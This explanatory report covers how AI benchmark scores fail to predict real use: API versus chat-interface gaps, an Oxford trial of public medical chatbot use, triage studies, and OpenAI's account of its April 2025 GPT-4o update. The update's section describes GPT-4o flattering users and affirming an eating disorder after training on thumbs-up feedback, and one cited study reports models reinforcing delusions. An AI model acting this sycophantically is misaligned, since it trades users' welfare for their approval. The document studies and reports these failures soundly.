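HealthBench Professional (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions from clinicians. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make a model fail. For comparison, specialists in the relevant field answered the same questions with web access and no time limit. GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for medical professionals, scored highest, above both the specialists and GPT-5.4 on its own. The same model can therefore score differently depending on the product around it.

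## The same benchmarks run through the API and through the chat window

Developers and researchers run most benchmarks through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to a model and receive its reply. Most people use the same models through a chat window, in a product the company has built around them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the same questions were sent both ways, to see whether API scores describe what users get.

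Context validity is whether a measurement made in one setting, such as the API, holds in another, such as the chat window. A maths benchmark run through the API could have good construct validity, because it measures mathematical ability, and still overstate how well the chat product does maths.

### The layers between a model and its users

A programmer who uses an API writes the instructions, chooses many of the settings and gets back plain text. In a chat product, the company makes most of these choices. Wang and colleagues divide the path from question to answer into nine layers.

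| Layer | What may differ in the chat window | What the study did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The page may reformat what the user types | Sent identical plain text |
| Account and routing | Different accounts or requests may go to different versions | Kept network and subscription the same |
| User context | Custom instructions, memory and earlier chats | Switched them off |
| Company instructions | A hidden text, the system prompt, comes before the user's message | Added similar prompts to the API |
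| Generation settings | The company sets the randomness and amount of reasoning | Varied both in the API |
| Servers | Requests may run on separate machines under other rules | Could not observe this |
| Model | The product may use another version of the model | Chose the closest documented match |
| Tools | The product may search the web unprompted | Switched tools off where possible |
| Output | The product may format or filter the reply | Converted both replies to plain text |

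Some of these differences are public. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, and that updates to it don't apply to the API.

Changes in these layers can make a product worse while the API stays the same. In March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its replies short. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, but a broader set later showed that the instruction about length caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The API was unaffected, so benchmarks run through it would have missed all three changes.

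### How the audit worked

Wang and colleagues tested GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes.

Six of the nine benchmarks test general ability: ARC (school science), GSM8K (school maths), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Together, the full versions have 28,659 questions, too many to put through a chat window repeatedly, so the team used 858 that other researchers had chosen as especially informative. The team also used 200 questions from BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, and 200 expert-level factual questions from AA-Omniscience.

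The ninth benchmark, AITA, tests sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. It is named after a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The benchmark has 100 pairs of posts. Each pair contains a post whose author was judged not at fault by other users, and a rewritten version in which the author is at fault. A model counts as sycophantic on a pair if it sides with the author both times, and its score is the percentage of pairs in which it doesn't.

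Between 6 March and 24 May 2026, software typed each question into a real browser and sent it through the API within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to cause any difference between the answers. It did this five times per question. Each question began a new chat, with memory and other personal features off, and each run used a new browser profile. Gemini doesn't let users switch off web search, so every question to Gemini, through the browser or the API, included a request not to search.

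The same programs marked both sets of answers. One of the researchers checked 1,280 answers by hand, mostly ones marked wrong, and found that the programs had read 98.7% of them correctly. The team also compared three accounts per company on BBQ and found no significant differences, though scores for the ChatGPT accounts ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%.

### Where the chat window scored lower

Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat window (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Results were also more consistent through the API, with an average test-retest agreement of 96.9%, compared with 94.8% in the chat window. Test-retest agreement is the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. If a model answers a question correctly in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs match, so the agreement is 60%.

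The table shows the API's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means that the chat window did better.

| System | All nine | Six general tests | BBQ | AITA | AA-Omniscience | Test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.7 | −2.5 | −3.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 28.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
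| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 11.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

ChatGPT accounted for most of the loss in general ability. Claude and Gemini lost two points or less on the six general tests. Even a small loss can matter near the top of the scale. The average GSM8K score fell only from 98.7% to 97.0%, but the share of wrong answers more than doubled.

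The largest general loss may have been temporary. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT score varied widely between runs, all of which took place on 8 March, three days after the model's launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* described the rollout as gradual. ChatGPT may have skipped the reasoning step on some questions, but this can't fully explain the loss, because the API version scored 85% with reasoning off.

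AITA alone accounts for about 39% of the average gap, which would be 2.3 points without it. Claude Haiku sided with both authors in 27% of the pairs through the API and in 56% in the chat window. The difference is large, but the score doesn't show whether the API version judged the disputes better or was just harsher, because a model that blamed both authors would get a perfect score.

A chat version that guessed more often could also score lower on AA-Omniscience without knowing less, because the score leaves out questions that a model declines to answer. Gemini Fast's score fell furthest, from 63% to 53%. Searching the web despite being asked not to would more likely have raised its score.

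After a correction for the number of comparisons, systems did significantly better through the API in 40 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, and significantly better in the chat window in two. Both of those were with GPT 5.3 Instant, on HellaSwag and BBQ. It also did better in the chat window on AITA, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues liken the size of ChatGPT's gap between API and chat window scores to a downgrade to the previous model version, which is a little misleading. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 without reasoning had an average absolute difference of 4.5 points across the nine benchmarks. But the newer model scored lower on eight of them, so the 4.5 points don't measure what a user would lose by going back a version.

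### Whether the rankings held

People often use benchmark scores to rank products, and a ranking could stay the same even if every score fell. The team compared the API and chat rankings of the seven systems using a rank correlation, which considers only the order of the systems. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks.

The rankings changed most where the systems were nearly equal. On GSM8K, the correlation between API and chat results was 0.07, but the API scores ranged only from 97.9% to 99.1%, a difference of about three questions out of 237. Chance could reorder those systems even between two sets of API runs. On AA-Omniscience, where the API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. The ranking by average score across all nine benchmarks also changed little, with Gemini Thinking first and Claude Haiku last in both the API and the chat window.

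Some reversals would still matter to a buyer. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). A buyer who used the API scores to choose the less biased model for ChatGPT would have chosen the wrong one.

### Trying to reproduce the chat window through the API

If outside researchers could copy the chat window's settings, they could keep using the API, which is faster and cheaper. The team first tried adding system prompts to the API requests, using the unofficial or published versions available for five of the seven systems. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat window's 94.8%.

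Wang and colleagues conclude that the prompts did not close the accuracy gap, because 22 of the 45 combinations still differed significantly. When their published scores for these five systems are averaged, however, the chat window was 3.4 points behind the plain API but only about 0.5 points behind the API with a system prompt. The prompts lowered the API's average by roughly the right amount, but often on the wrong benchmarks or for the wrong systems, as the AITA scores show.

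| System | Plain API | API with system prompt | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

The prompt lowered GPT 5.4 Thinking's score by 11.4 points, slightly more than the chat window's drop of 9.2. It lowered Gemini's score by much more than the chat window did, and it raised Claude Opus's score. Hidden instructions seem able to cause gaps of this size, but researchers can't rely on approximate copies to predict how a particular product will behave. The copies may also have been incomplete or out of date. Anthropic publishes only one version of its core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search off, and keeps the others private. The five systems did not include Claude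 Haiku, which had the largest gap on AITA.

The team then varied the randomness of the output and the amount of reasoning for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. Changing the randomness made no significant difference. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in one of eight tests, in which GPT 5.4's HellaSwag score varied by 2.2 points. These settings therefore probably didn't cause the gaps on BBQ and HellaSwag. The results are weaker evidence about AITA and WinoGrande, which had the largest average gaps but weren't part of this experiment.

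### Which model answers in the chat window

Companies generally don't reveal which exact model version produces each chat reply. Wang and colleagues matched products to API models by name and documentation, so some of the gap may come from different models rather than from the layers around the model. They call this a central limitation.

A version mismatch between the API and the chat window is probably less of a concern for GPT 5.3 Instant. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.3 Chat*, the API name used in the audit points to the version currently in ChatGPT. The scores still differed, with some higher through the API and others higher through the chat window. However, a shared product name doesn't guarantee the same version. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, its programming product Codex kept the July version under the same name.

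The limitation matters most to someone trying to find the cause of the gap. For someone who wants to know how good ChatGPT is, a score from a different model is no more useful than one from the same model with different instructions. The audit's use of paid accounts, including ChatGPT Enterprise, matters more to that reader, because people on free plans may get different results.

Earlier work also suggests that subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct for the gap. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination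 of model and access route. The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. By October, helpful behaviour was more common, although the API model's name had not changed.

Safety filters can also make a product more cautious than its API. *Dual Standards* (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and reports stricter moderation in both web interfaces. OpenAI tests the model itself for disallowed content, without the product's additional safeguards, so a poor result may overstate the risk to users. A good maths score may similarly exaggerate how much help users get.

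### Using API scores to judge a product

An API score is reasonable evidence about a chat product when the models being compared score far apart, as they did on AA-Omniscience. It is weak evidence when they score within a few points of each other, and weaker still for sycophancy, where the gap between API and chat scores ranged from −3 to 28 points. A company that wants to know how its chatbot behaves with users should test the finished product, and test it again after changing the instructions or settings.

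OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report which model they tested, its reasoning setting, its tools, its safeguards and the software around it. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, because users are likely to rely on that kind of interface.

Testing through the chat window still leaves out the user. In the audit, software typed in complete questions and other software read the answers, whereas a person may omit an important detail or misunderstand the reply.

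## The Oxford trial: accurate models, unhelped users

A University of Oxford trial tested how members of the public fare when they question a chatbot themselves and have to act on its replies. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to work out what might be wrong with a patient and where the patient should go for help. Most of them could consult a chatbot. The team also put the same questions to the models directly, to see how much of the models' accuracy carried over to their users.

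### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details, as a real patient's story would. The doctors revised the texts until they agreed on which of five options was best: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

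Participants imagined being the patient. The team randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it replies) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each person answered for at most two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group.

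Everyone answered two questions. One asked which service the patient needed, and an answer was right only if it matched the doctors' choice. The other asked for all the medical conditions relevant to that decision. An answer to this question was right if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, and there was no penalty for wrong guesses. Software matched the answers, allowing for misspellings. It made four mistakes in 200 answers that the team scored by hand.

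### Where the correct conditions got lost

When the models received the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition had come up during each conversation, which shows where the drop occurred.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
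|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the user's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points on average when the model had only what the user typed instead of the full scenario. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer, after the user had seen a correct suggestion.

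That suggestion usually came with wrong ones. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were on the list. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users were only slightly better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

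The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and users. A model that listed five conditions had five chances to match the doctors' list, while the average user named little more than one condition. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people gave the answers in both groups. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 34.5% of chatbot users succeeded, about 48% of the control group did.

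### The choice of care

The results were different for the choice of where to seek care, which matters more than knowing the name of the condition. The models alone were right in 56.3% of cases on average (GPT-4o 64.7%, Command R+ 55.5%, Llama 3 48.8%). People using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have been right in 20%. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

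Users scored only about 12 points below the models here, largely because the models themselves were less accurate. Someone who followed a model's choice every time would have gone to the wrong place in 44% of cases. With Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users could be due to chance.

The chatbots could have had a modest benefit or harm despite the lack of a significant difference from the control group. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is five to six percentage points. Bean and colleagues nevertheless write in a web summary that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this for naming conditions but not for choosing where to go, and the trial had no group that relied on judgement alone.

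### What went wrong in the conversations

To see how the losses happened, the team read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones.

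Some users asked narrow questions that steered the reply, such as "Could this be related to stress?" One held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. Another trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term in the user's message, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in the UK.

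In the most alarming example, two people described the brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, an important sign of a bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the different replies as inconsistency. The first reply was still dangerous, because that user had reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which could also mean meningitis. A doctor would have asked how the headache began.

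Users sometimes corrected a model. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected the conversation and reached the right answer.

### Exam questions as a predictor

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues tested whether two cheaper methods would have predicted these results. In one, they tested the models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. This gave each model an exam score for each scenario, 30 in all, to compare with its users' results.

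The exam scores were higher than the users' scores in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for the choice of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' scores, so subtracting a fixed amount from them would not give a good estimate of how users would do. For example, a model's exam score on gallstones was little help in predicting its users' results on the gallstones scenario.

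Some of the exam scores were too rough to predict anything, because only six questions were about tinnitus and only ten were about brain haemorrhage. The trial also tested only three models, so it can't show whether people would do better with a model that scores much higher on exams, which a hospital choosing between models would want to know.

### Simulated patients as a predictor

The other method replaced each participant with a language model. GPT-4o, instructed to use everyday language and short messages, played the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Both rates were well above those of the real participants.

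The team then used linear regression to test whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. A coefficient of 1 would mean that if one scenario's simulated score was 10 points higher than another's, its human score would also be 10 points higher, while 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Model consulted | Choice of care | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
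| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The coefficients for the choice of care may understate how well the simulation separates hard scenarios from easy ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong, giving a score of 100% or 0%. If people scored 30% on every scenario where the simulated patients scored 0%, and 60% on every scenario where they scored 100%, the simulation would separate the hard scenarios from the easy ones perfectly, but the coefficient would be only 0.3. The same effect can't explain the coefficients for conditions, which are close to zero or negative. However, each coefficient is based on only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide.

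### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) suggests why simulations overstate chatbots' performance, although it concerns customer service. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 tasks for an airline and an online shop, and 31 language models played customers in the same tasks. A GPT-5.2 agent served them all, completing 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

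People were terser and less polite than the GPT-4o simulator. Of their messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. In the paper's example, a typical person writes "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", whereas a simulator gives the full name, email address, order number and date at once. The Oxford participants made the agent's job harder in the same way when they left out symptoms.

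More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to behave more like the real customers, some of its habits became more like theirs, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The agent did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, probably because those models had trouble following the task instructions.

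The study also casts doubt on automatic records of success. Software marked a task as complete if the shop's or airline's database ended up in the expected state. Customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from the check, which can't recognise a correct refusal or an alternative solution, and from errors that other researchers have found in the tasks.

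Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons, as long as people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. They warn that their results may not extend to medicine. The Oxford simulation used only one simulator, so the evidence against simulated patients is weaker than the evidence against simulated customers.

### Objections to the trial

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now more than two years old. They connected the models to their own chat page through an API, so people using ChatGPT itself might have had different results. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

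Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. They received £2.25 to read about symptoms and pass them on. Real patients can feel where the pain is, answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and have a stronger reason to read a long reply carefully. But they may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. The scenarios could therefore have made the chatbots look worse or better than they would in practice.

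The control group was free to search, so theKIND of comparison was demanding. The trial shows that these chatbots didn't improve on what people in the UK already do, but it can't show whether they are better than no help at all. A chatbot might compare more favourably in a country without an equivalent of the NHS website. The comparison has also become harder to repeat, because search engines now often show AI-written summaries, which were in limited use in 2024.

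### Evidence from newer models

No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with newer models. The closest is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial with 6,360 participants. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, made a first guess, consulted either DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again. The trial finished in July 2025, but no results seem to have appeared.

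Its design has one clear advantage over Oxford's, since the first guess lets the team measure how much each person's answer changed. However, the team excluded people who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek or under three minutes with a search engine. This could have biased the results by removing more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group.

In one trial, access to a language model did improve diagnosis, but the participants were medical students. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports that 34 students with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for 34 students in the control group. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with access did so, compared with none of the control group. Medical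 students know which symptoms matter and can often tell whether a suggestion makes sense, so they are better prepared for both steps at which the Oxford participants lost correct answers. The result suggests that access to an accurate model can help people who have some expertise.

*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for safety reasons, but in up to six conversations they stepped in with a correction or extra information. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the chatbot left patients better off.

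In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2, without human users, on 45 cases based on real patients' descriptions. The models chose the right level of care 63.3% of the time on average, but only 13.4% of the time when self-care was enough, because they recommended professional care in almost every case. Prompts modelled on how experienced people make decisions raised accuracy on the self-care cases to 29.8% at best.

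*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 chose exactly the expected level of care in 77.3% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. In high-risk cases, they recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8%, 16% and 22% of responses respectively. The best of these results are better than those of the Oxford models, but the cases were different and no patient had to describe them.

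Newer models also still tend to give advice before they have the facts. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models four cases that each begin with a vague message. One patient, who writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. None of the models asked this patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Across the four cases, nine of the 12 first replies recommended home treatment before the patient had answered any question.

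An instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced the nine to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication straight away. Early advice isn't always unsafe, and most of the original replies also contained useful questions, but a patient who stops reading after the advice about bland food won't answer them. With four cases and one run of each, the experiment shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

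### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A newer product, ChatGPT Health, also prompted a dispute about triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. OpenAI launched the consumer health service in January 2026. In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that the service had under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending care that was not urgent enough.

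The team wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for the emergency department. In the prompt, the team told it to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

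Supplementary tables by Ramaswamy and colleagues show that the 52% represents 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It directed the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Including these responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. In the mildest cases, it recommended too much care in 65% of responses.

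In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned whether having to answer with a letter had caused the failures. They gave the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six general-purpose models and changed the wording and the answer format. The table below shows the results. The emergency column covers the four case descriptions behind the original 52%.

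| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters, and this step lost information. Every emergency answer that counted as under-triage received a C. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, but to go to the emergency department if a test result was high or they couldn't do the test. The four-letter scale has no letter for conditional advice like this. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient would have to check or report.

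A multiple-choice format can also lower a model's score. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma case in only four of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. The team concluded that the format, rather than the models' capability, caused the failures. After the larger experiment, they withdrew the general claim that natural conversation corrects triage errors and added the word "only" to their paper's title.

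The answer format doesn't seem to explain ChatGPT Health's worst results. On the asthma case with test results, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 attempts with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 13 of 16, including the version without the added complications. Since the format was the same, the difference must come from the product or its model, which appears in the study's log as a version of GPT-5 mini. But on the asthma case without test results, the six models also under-triaged in eight of 12 attempts.

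Physicians disagree about whether the asthma answers were wrong. Three physicians had agreed on the original answer key, which cites asthma guidelines, but the physician who audited the second study didn't think the patient needed the emergency department. ChatGPT Health therefore probably has a weakness in judging asthma, but there is no reliable estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

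*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary by a patient safety specialist, cites the ChatGPT Health study and the Oxford trial as evidence that models do well with orderly case summaries and worse with incomplete information. The Oxford trial supports this view, but the ChatGPT Health study offers little support for it in emergencies, because all its cases were orderly and the product under-triaged emergencies slightly more often when the cases included measurements (56% against 47%).

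Neither triage study let the patient reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose giving models scripted answers to their questions before scoring the final advice. That would test the models better, but it would still not measure the larger of the two losses in the Oxford trial, which came from users misunderstanding or ignoring the advice.

### Accuracy as a stand-in for helpfulness

The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how much a more accurate model would help. About 72% of the correct conditions that the models could name alone came up in conversations with users, and at most about half of those reached users' final answers. If a new model were always right on its own and these two rates stayed the same, users' success would rise from 34.5% to about 36%. If the model stayed the same but users picked out three-quarters of the correct suggestions, their success would rise to about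 51%, slightly above the control group's.

This is only an illustration. A better model might also ask better questions and explain its suggestions more clearly, and some users may have named conditions that never came up in the conversation. But the illustration shows why accuracy was a poor measure of helpfulness in naming conditions, where the models alone were already close to perfect. Greater accuracy could have helped more with the choice of care, because the models alone were wrong in 44% of cases and better advice could have prevented some of the users' mistakes.

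Asking users for their opinions wouldn't have revealed the problem either. After the trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had been less likely to name a relevant condition.

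## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval and user welfare

In the Oxford trial, users' approval of GPT-4o was a poor guide to how much it had helped them. A similar gap between approval and benefit appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

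About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and it published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), is brief and attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training and testing in more detail. Outsiders can't check most of this account, and OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

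### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, among other things. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

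This signal is user-centred in an obvious sense, and OpenAI says it is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

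An invented example shows how an extra signal can shift training towards flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If it makes up half, the honest reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

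### What the checks before launch showed

OpenAI checked the new model in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Included no test for sycophancy |
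| Expert testers | Long, informal conversations with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

An A/B test compares the responses of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. It was a poor safeguard here because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. A model trained to earn users' approval should score well on such ratings whether or not its advice has improved.

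The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it hadn't made their work part of the launch process. It therefore had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had liked it, a decision it now calls wrong.

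OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. The company also planned broader offline tests and a trial phase for volunteers. Letting test results block a launch matters as much as running the tests, because OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception in April but mostly used them to track progress.

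In the first post, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of default personalities. That choice helps accommodate different tastes, but users who enjoy flattery could choose a more flattering personality.

### Votes on public leaderboards

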